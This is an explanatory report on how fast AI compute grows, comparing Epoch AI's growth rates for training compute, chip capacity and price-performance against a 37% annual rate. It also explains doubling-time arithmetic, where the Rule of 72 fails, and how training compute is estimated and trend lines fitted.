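# Can AI compute keep growing by about 37% a year? Growth rates, doubling times and what they show

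## What AI compute is and which of its measures grow by about 37% a year

AI compute is the calculating power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialized processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium line, which companies install by the thousand in data centers that supply power and cooling. During training, software uses a large body of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs its task well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user, is called inference.

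Models trained on more compute have usually performed better, so developers have used more every year. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute behind the leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, which has led people to ask how long such growth can continue. But "AI compute" can refer to several quantities. One grows fivefold a year and others grow by about a third, so a rate of 37% a year would be ordinary for some and a sharp slowdown for others.

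### Operations and speed

The basic unit of AI compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or cluster of chips performs per second, which is its speed.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nvidia's H100, the chip that accounted for most spending on AI hardware in 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a hundred thousand H100s would need about 58 days for a run of Grok 4's size. Real clusters take longer, partly because chips wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in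 machine learning hardware* (2023) gives 20% to 70% of top speed as the likely range in training, and at half speed the same run would take close to four months.

Some of the disagreement about growth rates comes from number formats such as 16-bit. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip processes them faster. The same H100 reaches about 495 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit ones. Over the past decade, developers have learned to work with shorter numbers. Studies that count this change find faster growth in the same chips than studies that hold the number format fixed, which capture only the gains from better manufacturing and design.

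### Stock and flow

Training compute is measured for a single model. Computing capacity is the combined speed of all the AI chips in existence or in use at a given time. Capacity additions are the combined speed of the AI chips that companies buy in a given period, usually a quarter.

For example, the cars on a country's roads are a stock, and the cars that dealers sell in a year are a flow. In an old market, sales can jump by half while the number of cars on the road barely changes, because one year's sales are small compared with the existing fleet. In a young market, the fleet can grow faster than sales. Suppose a country without cars buys 100 in one year, 250 in the next and 625 in the year after. Sales grow 2.5 times a year, but the fleet goes from 100 to 350 to 975, growing 3.5 times and then 2.8 times. AI chips are a young market, so the flow and the stock need not grow at the same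 rate, and quoting one rate for the other can be a large error.

Chips differ too much in performance for a plain count to measure either quantity, so analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents, multiples of the performance of one H100. In Epoch AI's data on chip sales, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100 and its newer B300 as about 2.5. Google's TPU v5e counts as 0.2, and the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, as 0.15. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, held about 1.5 million in November.

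Even careful writers confuse the number of AI chips with their combined speed. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (August 2026), Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote that data centers held about 20 million AI chips and that this number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, their source for the current number, publishes a nine-month doubling time for the combined speed of the chips sold each quarter, not for the number of chips. The number grows more slowly because each generation of chips is faster than the last. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, delivered about 800,000 chips in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, while the combined speed of the chips delivered doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

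Epoch AI has itself been imprecise about the difference between a stock and a flow. In an earlier item on its site, it reported that "total available computing capacity", a stock, had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, although it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the main growth rates as of late 2026 from fastest to slowest, including 37% a year. It also gives doubling times, meaning how long a quantity takes to double if its growth rate stays constant. Where Epoch AI publishes only one of the two figures, the other is calculated from it.

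| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest single AI data center | about 3.3 times | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity additions | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Performance per chip, "raw machine learning performance" | 1.6 times (60%) | about 1.5 years | since 2015 | Epoch AI |
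| Price-performance of the chips that companies buy | 49% | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| **Rate to be tested** | **37%** | **2.2 years** | | |
| Performance per chip, 32-bit arithmetic (older study) | about 35% | 2.3 years | 2010 to 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance across chip generations | about 32% | 2.5 years | since the early 2010s | Epoch AI |

In the table, a frontier model is one of the models trained with the most compute when it was released. Epoch AI counts the top five here. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation.

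One institute produced every rate in the table, partly from overlapping databases of models, chips and chip sales, so agreement between two of its chip-level rates is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate research groups would be. For growth in training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, and the recommended summary figure in an earlier analysis of notable and frontier models was 4 to 5 times. Capacity additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, before settling at about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

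None of these measures grows at close to 37% a year. At that rate, a quantity takes almost three years to grow as much as capacity additions now grow in one, and about five years to grow as much as frontier training compute does in one. Over three years, growth of 37% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.6. At their current rates, capacity additions would grow about 16-fold in that time (2.5 times a year) and frontier training compute 125-fold (5 times a year).

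### Where 37% belongs

Growth of about 37% a year is ordinary for measures of individual chips. The nearest published figure is from Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips had risen by 36% a year, with a similar trend in 32-bit arithmetic. The 2023 hardware study, which covered 47 chips, found the same doubling time, with a range of 2.1 to 2.6 years, or roughly 31% to 39% a year. It also found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, or grew by about 39% a year, with a much wider range. Older work by Epoch AI found that speed per dollar grew by about 40% a year for the GPUs that researchers typically used in machine learning and about 26% a year for the top GPUs of each period.

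Newer estimates are higher. The 49% estimate for price-performance since 2023 has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, so 37% is barely inside it. Growth was also uneven over that period. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then came close to doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimated trend therefore depends heavily on its start and end dates.

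Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, or 60%, compared with 35% in the older study. Number formats probably explain much of the difference, since the older study counted only 32-bit arithmetic and the common formats for AI have since shrunk to 8 or 4 bits. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from smaller formats are used up. If so, about 35% may be the better guide to the coming years, even though it comes from older data.

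Energy efficiency, the computation that a chip delivers per watt, probably grows more slowly than 37% a year. The same overview gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29%. These figures conflict, and the 2023 study's doubling time of 3 years (26% a year) supports the lower one. Memory improved even more slowly in that study, where the amount of memory on a chip and the rate at which data can move in and out of it each doubled about every four years, or by 19% a year. A chip's top speed can therefore rise by 37% a year without its useful output rising as much. Useful output can also grow faster than raw compute, because software and system design matter too. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

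Totals grow much faster than chip speed because they depend on more than the speed of each chip. Capacity additions equal the number of chips companies buy multiplied by the speed of each. If chips became 37% faster every year, companies would have to buy about 82% more of them each year for additions to grow 2.5 times a year. Frontier training compute has also grown because developers have trained for longer and used more chips in each run. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, but this cannot continue forever because a developer's share of the world's chips cannot exceed 100%.

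### A rate to be tested

This report tests a growth rate of 37% a year. That is close to the growth in chip performance, both per chip and per dollar, over the past decade or so, and far below the current growth in total compute. None of the published estimates above is exactly 37%, and no one has forecast that rate.

The 37% rate raises two questions: whether chips can keep improving at about this pace, in speed or in speed per dollar, and whether total AI compute can keep growing at least this fast once the rush of the mid-2020s runs into limits on money, electricity and factory space. The answers can differ, because total compute would still grow if chip progress slowed but companies kept buying more chips. If spending on chips stopped rising, however, the compute added each year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar. Growth of about 37% a year, which now looks very low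 for total compute, would then be about the most that anyone could expect.

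## Converting a growth rate into a doubling time, and where the Rule of 72 fails

A quantity that grows by 37% a year doubles in 2.20 years, or a little over 26 months. The Rule of 72, a common mental shortcut, estimates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. At 37% it gives 1.95 years, which is about 12% too short. At the current growth rates of total AI compute, the error is more than a third.

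### The exact formula

Suppose a quantity grows by a fraction r every year, so that r is 0.37 for growth of 37%. After one year the quantity is (1 + r) times its original size, after two years (1 + r)² times, and after T years (1 + r)ᵀ times. The doubling time is the T for which

(1 + r)ᵀ = 2.

Logarithms solve this equation. The natural logarithm of a number, or ln, is the power of e (about 2.718) that equals the number. The logarithm of a power is the exponent times the logarithm of the base, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

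T × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and therefore T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

At 37% annual growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.37 = 0.6931 / 0.3148 = 2.20 years. Two years of growth multiply the quantity by 1.37 × 1.37 = 1.877, and the remaining fifth of a year multiplies it by about 1.066, for a total factor of about 2. A doubling time of T years converts back to an annual growth rate through r = 2^(1/T) − 1.

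An exercise on an Old Babylonian clay tablet, more than 3,500 years old, is to find how long a debt takes to double at 20% interest a year. The modern formula gives 3.80 years. The scribe used linear interpolation and got 3.79 years, according to *The oldest example of compound interest in Sumer* (2015). The debt is 1.728 times the loan after three years and 2.074 times after four, and a straight line between those two points crosses 2 at 3.79 years. The Rule of 72 gives 3.6 years, so the scribe's method was more accurate here.

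### Why the number is 72

The Rule of 72 also comes from compound interest. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli published it in Venice in 1494, giving the example that capital at 6% doubles in 12 years. He described the rule without deriving it, as the statistician Howard Wainer notes in *How the Rule of 72 Can Provide Guidance to Advance Your Wealth*, published in Chance.

A derivation appears in Smith (2000), in *The 72 Rule and Other Approximate Rules of Compound Interest*. For a small r, ln(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2. Putting this into the exact formula and simplifying gives

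T ≈ (ln 2 / r) × (1 + r/2).

With the rate as a percentage, R, this becomes T ≈ K/R, where K = 69.31 × (1 + R/200). The best numerator therefore rises with the rate, from 69.3 for very small rates to 71.74 at 7% and 72.09 at 8%. Savers and investors mostly deal with rates near 8%, so 72 works well for them. It is also easy to divide, because ten whole numbers between 1 and 72 go into it evenly.

The rule's fixed numerator makes it less accurate away from 8%. At lower rates it gives a doubling time that is slightly too long. In one of Wainer's examples, a person's weight rises by 1.44% a year, and the rule gives a doubling time of 50 years when the exact figure is 48.5. At higher rates the rule gives a time that is too short, and the error grows as the rate rises. Growth of 100% a year is a doubling every year, but the rule gives 0.72 years.

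The table compares exact doubling times with the Rule of 72's estimates for growth of 8% a year, 37% a year and three current rates for AI compute. Capacity additions are growing by 150% a year (a factor of 2.5), the largest single data center by 230% (a factor of 3.3) and frontier training compute by 400% (a factor of 5). The last column uses a corrected version of the rule.

| Growth per year | Exact doubling time | Rule of 72 | Error of the rule | Exact numerator | Corrected rule |
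|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.01 years | 9.00 years | under 0.1% | 72.1 | 9.00 years |
| 37% | 2.20 years | 1.95 years | 12% too short | 81.5 | 2.21 years |
| 150% | 9.1 months | 5.8 months | 37% too short | 113.5 | 9.5 months |
| 230% | 7.0 months | 3.8 months | 46% too short | 133.5 | 7.6 months |
| 400% | 5.2 months | 2.2 months | 58% too short | 172.3 | 6.1 months |

The rule is just as misleading for converting a doubling time into a growth rate. If frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months, or 0.43 years, dividing 72 by 0.43 gives growth of about 167% a year, but the true figure is 400%.

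### A corrected rule and its limits

An older version of Wikipedia's *Rule of 72* adjusts the numerator by 1 for every three percentage points that the rate R differs from 8%, making it 72 + (R − 8)/3. At 37%, the numerator is 81.7 and the doubling time is 2.21 years, within 0.3% of the exact answer.

The repair is nearly the same as Smith's derivation. Since 72 − 8/3 is 69.33, the corrected numerator equals 69.33 + R/3, while Smith's K is 69.31 + 0.347R. Smith also writes this as T ≈ 69.31/R + 0.35, which gives 2.22 years at 37%. Rounding 0.347 down to a third helps because both versions leave out the next term in the series, which is negative.

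Both versions fail for fast growth. The series for ln(1 + r) that Smith starts from is valid only up to r = 1, or 100% a year, and the main totals of AI compute grow faster than that. The corrected rule overstates the doubling time by about 5% at 150% a year and 18% at 400%. It also never gives a doubling time below four months, because the R/3 in the numerator always contributes a third of a year. For a quantity that grows eightfold a year, and so doubles every four months, the corrected rule gives 5.2 months.

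The Rule of 72 works better over a shorter period. Growth of 37% a year is the same as 8.2% a quarter, where the rule is almost exact: 72 divided by 8.2 is 8.8 quarters, or 2.20 years. But finding the quarterly rate takes a fourth root, which few people can do in their heads. Smith says his own improved formula is hardly easier to use than the exact one. Anyone with a calculator can use the exact formula instead.

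### Mistakes with units

The formula takes an annual growth rate, compounded once a year. Published growth figures for AI compute come in several other units, and "37" or "0.37" means a different growth rate in each.

| Statement | Growth factor per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 doublings a year | 1.29 | 29% | 32.4 months |
| **37% a year** | **1.37** | **37%** | **26.4 months** |
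| Continuous rate of 0.37 a year | 1.45 | 45% | 22.5 months |
| 0.37 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year | 2.34 | 134% | 9.8 months |
| 37% a quarter | 3.52 | 252% | 6.6 months |

Analysts track chip sales by quarter, and quarterly growth has to be compounded to get an annual rate. At 37% a quarter, sales reach 1.37⁴, or about 3.5, times their starting level in a year. That is an increase of about 252%, not the 148% you get by multiplying 37% by four. Annualizing a single quarter can still mislead, because one strong quarter is no reason to expect three more. Broadcom's estimated deliveries of AI chips rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, which would compound to more than seven times the starting level in a year if that rate continued.

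OOM figures are easy to misread as percentages. An OOM is a factor of ten, so 0.37 OOM a year means multiplying by 10 to the power 0.37, or 2.3, while growth of 37% a year is about 0.14 OOM. Epoch AI's dashboard can show its trends as growth factors, doubling times or OOM, so the growth of capacity additions can appear as 2.5 times a year, nine months or 0.40 OOM a year. A reader who takes 0.40 for 40% will conclude that additions double every two years and grow at almost exactly the rate of individual chips. The dashboard's 0.17 OOM a year for price-performance is growth of 49%, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Misreading it as 17% would give a doubling time of 4.4 years.

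Continuous rates mostly come from statistics. Analysts often estimate a growth rate with a log-linear fit, which means they draw a straight line through the logarithms of the data and measure its slope. The slope is in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year if the logarithms are base 10, and in doublings a year if they are base 2. If they are natural logarithms, the slope is a continuous rate, the rate of a quantity that compounds at every instant. A continuous rate of 0.37 multiplies a quantity by e to the power 0.37 in a year, which is growth of 45%.

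For a continuous growth rate, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, or 1.87 years at a rate of 0.37. Wainer's column calls this the exact equation for interest in general and adds that 69.3 would be slightly more accurate than 72, but both statements hold only for continuous compounding. A deposit that earns 6% once a year doubles in 11.90 years. The Rule of 72 gives 12 years, while ln 2 divided by the rate gives 11.55.

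A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year, which is the square root of 2, minus one. Another common mistake is to call this 50% a year, which would multiply the quantity by 2.25 in two years. Smith's table of rates gives 41.4%, while the Rule of 72 gives 36%. Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The Rule of 72 makes it look almost identical to growth of 37% a year, which the rule converts to a doubling time of 1.95 years. Over ten years, however, 37% a year multiplies a quantity by 23, and Moore's law multiplies it by 32. The mistaken 50% would multiply it by 58.

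People also confuse growth factors with percentages. A quantity that grows to 2.5 times its size in a year has grown by 150%, because the 2.5 includes the original quantity. Entering 250% in the formula gives a doubling time of 6.6 months instead of nine.

### Converting a range

An estimated growth rate usually comes with a range, and converting it into doubling times reverses the ends of the range and changes its shape. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for price-performance has an interval of 36% to 66%. The exact formula turns 36% into 2.3 years, 49% into 1.7 years and 66% into 1.4 years, so the lowest rate gives the longest doubling time. The 49% estimate is closer to the lower end of the growth range, 13 points above it and 17 points below the upper end, but its doubling time is closer to the shortest one, about four months from it and six from the longest.

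Doubling time is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, so equal changes in one produce unequal changes in the other. Raising growth from 10% to 20% a year cuts the doubling time from 7.3 years to 3.8, but raising it from 50% to 60% shortens it by less than three months. Similarly, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two lowers the growth rate from 100% to 41%, while lengthening it from three years to four lowers the rate only from 26% to 19%.

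One practical error is to average doubling times. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled. In a simplified version, it grows 6% in one year and doubles in the next. The doubling times for those years are 11.9 years and one year, which average 6.4 years. But over the two years performance per dollar rises 2.12-fold, or 46% a year, which is a doubling time of about 1.8 years.

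The other error is to judge how uncertain a forecast is by the width of its range in months, because a month matters far more when the doubling time is short. The interval for frontier training compute, 4 to 6 times a year, converts to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months, a gap of only about six weeks. The interval for price-performance spans more than ten months. Yet after three years, the two ends of the training-compute interval give 64-fold and 216-fold growth, a factor of 3.4 apart, while the ends for price-performance give about 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold growth, a factor of 1.8 apart.

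### A thousandfold increase

The same formula gives the time to reach any multiple if the natural logarithm of that multiple replaces ln 2. A thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor, which is 21.9 years at 1.37 times a year, 7.5 years at 2.5 times and 4.3 years at 5 times. Starting from late 2026, compute would reach a thousandfold increase in late 2048, mid-2034 and early 2031, respectively.

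A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so any error in the doubling time is multiplied by about ten. Smith extends the Rule of 72 to other multiples and gets a numerator of about 240 for a tenfold increase, so the numerator for a thousandfold increase is about 720. At 37% annual growth, this gives 19.5 years, about two and a half years too few. At fivefold annual growth, it gives 1.8 years, less than half the true time.

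The error is just as serious when the calculation starts from a doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a trend from 2019 to 2025 in which the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months. It converts this to growth of over 200% a year and a more than thousandfold increase in six years. Both figures are right, since doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year and about 1,250-fold in six years. The Rule of 72 would have given 123% a year and only about a 124-fold increase.

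### What a doubling time assumes

Growing by 37% a year and doubling every 2.2 years describe the same growth in different units, and neither is evidence that the growth will continue. The doubling time sounds more like a forecast because it implies a date by which the quantity will have doubled, but that date is right only if the growth rate stays the same. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) includes this condition in its definition of exponential growth, under which the time to double is constant when the percentage growth is constant.

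Any two measurements of a growing quantity yield a doubling time, even if the growth rate changed between them. Capacity additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times in 2024, or 15-fold over the two years. That gives a doubling time of 6.1 months, but additions doubled in under five months in the first year and in about nine in the second. Someone who had projected the 2023 rate over the following two years would have expected a 36-fold rise, but the slower rate produced only about a sixfold one. To show that a rate is constant, an analyst needs many measurements and must check that the early and late ones give the same rate. Finding out whether past technologies grew at a constant rate for long requires historical data.

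Demographers have long known about this problem. The Population Reference Bureau's *Population Handbook* advises against projecting future population from a doubling time, because growth rates change over the decades involved, but recommends the figure as a vivid way to show how fast a population is growing now. One of its own examples would make an odd forecast, since Poland's population would have taken about 875 years to double at its 2009 growth rate.

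World population is a test of the warning. In 1975 it was about 4 billion and growing by 1.9% a year, and Bartlett calculated that at this rate it would double in 36 years, by 2011. The United Nations' *Day of Eight Billion, 15 November 2022* (2022) gives that date for the birth of the eight-billionth person, 47 years after Bartlett's starting point, so growth averaged about 1.5% a year. Bartlett already knew of a report that growth had slipped to 1.64%, but even that rate would have given a doubling time of about 43 years, four years too short. The slowdown doesn't refute him, because his aim was to show that steady growth could not last, and he cautioned that his similar calculations for fossil fuels were "not predictions of the future".

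*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) goes further and rejects doubling times for anything except exponential growth. Its example is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. On one such curve, the doubling time is 540 years when measured from the year 1000, 490 years from 1100 and 40 years from 2000. This is a good reason to always give a date with a doubling time, but a weaker reason to abandon the measure, since a doubling time that changes can still describe growth at a given moment. PRB's advice to use the figure for the present and not for the future seems better for AI compute too.

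### Does each doubling add as much as all earlier growth?

According to a popular saying about exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Bartlett illustrated it with the legend of a king who must put one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fourth square takes 8 grains, and the first three hold 7 in total. The article says that the increase in any doubling is approximately equal to all the preceding growth, but the *English transcript of Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, a talk by Bartlett on the same theme, says that it is greater. On the chessboard it is greater by exactly one grain, the one the king started with.

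O'Neill and colleagues apply the saying to AI and give it as the reason why exponential growth becomes explosive and cannot last. But for a stock, such as the world's computing capacity, the saying is true of any doubling. If capacity goes from 15 million to 30 million H100-equivalents, the increase equals everything that existed before, whether it takes nine months or twenty years and whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. World population doubled between 1975 and 2022 while its growth rate was falling. So the saying is not evidence that growth is exponential rather than slowing.

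For a flow, such as yearly oil use or chip sales, the saying is a claim about totals that can be false. Bartlett quotes President Jimmy Carter, who said in 1977 that the world had used more oil in each of the two preceding decades than in all earlier history, and attributes this to growth of 7% a year. If the 7% is a continuous rate, a decade's use is 101% of all earlier use. If it compounds once a year, the figure is 97% and Carter's claim is slightly wrong. Both calculations assume the same growth rate all the way back.

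When the growth rate changes, the computing speed companies buy in one doubling time can differ greatly from the total they bought before. If capacity additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the AI chips bought in the next nine months will have only a few percent more total computing speed than all those sold before them, so the saying nearly holds. If growth in additions suddenly dropped to 37% a year, additions would take 2.2 years to double, and companies would buy about three times as much computing speed in that time as in all the years before.

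## How the growth of training compute is measured

Most published figures for training compute are estimates by outsiders. Some developers state how many FLOP a training run took, but others give only the size of the model or the number of chips, or nothing. Epoch AI's published growth rate of 5x a year for frontier language models is the slope of a line fitted to a few dozen such estimates, so it depends on how good the estimates are and which models are included.

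### Counting the operations

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To process an input, it multiplies parts of the input by parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. Each connection in the network takes one multiplication and one addition, so one run through the network, called a forward pass, costs about two FLOP per connection. In training, a backward pass then works out how to change each parameter, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Each training example therefore costs about three forward passes, and the total is

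training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × examples × epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through all the training data.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* applies this to the Transformer, the network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's language models are based on. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass takes about 310 million FLOP per token, with about 250 million in the main layers and 61 million in the last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. The researchers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. Training therefore took 3 × 310 million × 7.5 billion FLOP, or about 7 × 10¹⁸.

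For language models, analysts often shorten the formula to 6 × parameters × tokens. For the Transformer, which has 213 million parameters, this gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is more than a third too high, because about 60 million of the parameters are in tables that convert words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

### Multiplying chips by time

If a developer describes its hardware instead of its model, analysts can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the share of top speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, works through ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI built in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips do in one day. The V100 has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s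 in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilization the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

OpenAI did not publish the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI had to assume both. At 50% utilization, the top of the typical range for large runs, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Published utilization rates vary even more widely, from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to almost 57% for Google's LaMDA, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a developer has published enough about the model.

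### How large the errors are

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. It expects the true value to fall within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate 90% of the time, within a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and within a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. An estimate is usually still confident if the utilization rate is unknown. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the researchers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster specialized circuits. Those details could change the estimate by a factor of 4, so it is graded only likely. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

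These margins are wide, but growth over several years is much larger. Epoch AI lists the training compute of GPT-3 (May 2020) as 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that of Grok 4 (July 2025) as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a 1,600-fold increase in 5.1 years, or growth by a factor of 4.2 a year. If the true figure for Grok 4 were three times lower, the annual factor would be 3.4, and if it were three times higher, 5.3.

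With dozens of models, independent errors partly cancel out, but an error shared by all recent estimates changes the slope of the trend line. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, an assumption that is harder to check as developers publish less.

### Fitting the line

Analysts measure the growth of training compute by choosing a set of models and fitting a log-linear trend to each model's training compute against its release date. Many studies then estimate an interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws models at random from the set to form a new set of the same size, in which some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a new line, repeats the process 500 or 1,000 times and reports a range of slopes, such as the middle 90%. The interval shows how much the slope depends on particular models within the set. It does not account for errors that the compute estimates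 share, or for the possibility that another set of models would have been a better choice.

The choice of models often affects the estimated growth rate more than the uncertainty shown by the bootstrap interval. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010 for all notable models (interval 3.7 to 4.6) and 5.3 times a year for frontier models (4.9 to 5.7). The intervals do not overlap, even though the data come from the same database. A model counts as notable if it is often cited, set a record on a recognized test, has historical importance or is widely used. Notable models therefore vary widely in training compute. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google DeepMind released SigLIP, an image model that took less than 1/4,000 as much.

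A growth rate fitted to a small, hand-picked set of models is less reliable. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to 12 "representative" models from 2012 to 2026 and finds that training compute grew 3.5 times a year, doubling every 6.6 months. Its first and last points alone imply about 4.8 times a year, so the other ten models must lower the slope considerably. It also puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

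### Three eras of growth

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later work in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted separate lines to three groups. The growth factors in the last column are calculated from the doubling times.

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
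|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 times |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 times |

Growth of 37% a year, a doubling every 26.4 months, falls within the interval for the period before 2010, so training compute may have grown at about that rate for more than half a century. Sevilla and colleagues note that this roughly matched Moore's law, so researchers mostly used whatever extra computing the faster chips gave them. Around 2010, with the rise of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), training compute began to grow much faster than chip speed.

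The large-scale group is the weakest part of the study. It starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and contains models from large companies that used roughly a hundred times more compute than other models of their time. Sevilla and colleagues picked the group by intuition and then found a statistical rule that fitted their choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction and warn that the slower growth in this group may be noise.

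The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. For 2016 to 2022, the large-scale models alone give a doubling time of 10.7 months (growth of about 2.2 times a year), with an interval that reaches 25.6 months. All models together give 6.7 months (about 3.5 times a year). Moving the start of the deep learning era from 2010 to 2012 matters much less, changing the doubling time by only 0.1 months.

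Earlier studies used even fewer models. OpenAI based its 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time on 15 systems. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven more and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of over two years, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Epoch AI's newer list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and by that figure GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much. The newer figure probably leaves out the compute for the simulated games that generated AlphaGo Zero's training data. Lyzhov's conclusion that growth had stalled depended on one estimate and on the decision to count those games as training.

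### The 2024 study and the slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It dropped the old large-scale group and defined a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Applying this rule requires no judgment about individual models, and the results barely change with any cut-off from the top 1 to the top 20.

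A straight line fitted to frontier models from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth in training compute of 5.3 times a year, but a line with a bend fits much better. Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and the bent line scored better in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. The bend falls around 2018 (interval October 2016 to August 2019), and growth after it is 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9).

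This rate depends on two choices that could reasonably be made differently. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers, and including them lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Allowing the trend line to jump as well as bend raises the rate to 4.8 times a year without the AlphaGo models and 4.4 with them.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrive.

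Language models were also catching up with the largest game-playing and image systems. Because they started far below those systems, the training compute of all notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024. After they reached the frontier, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, growth among the ten largest slowed to a factor of about 5 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Growth was similar at the leading companies, with a factor of 5 a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 at Meta.

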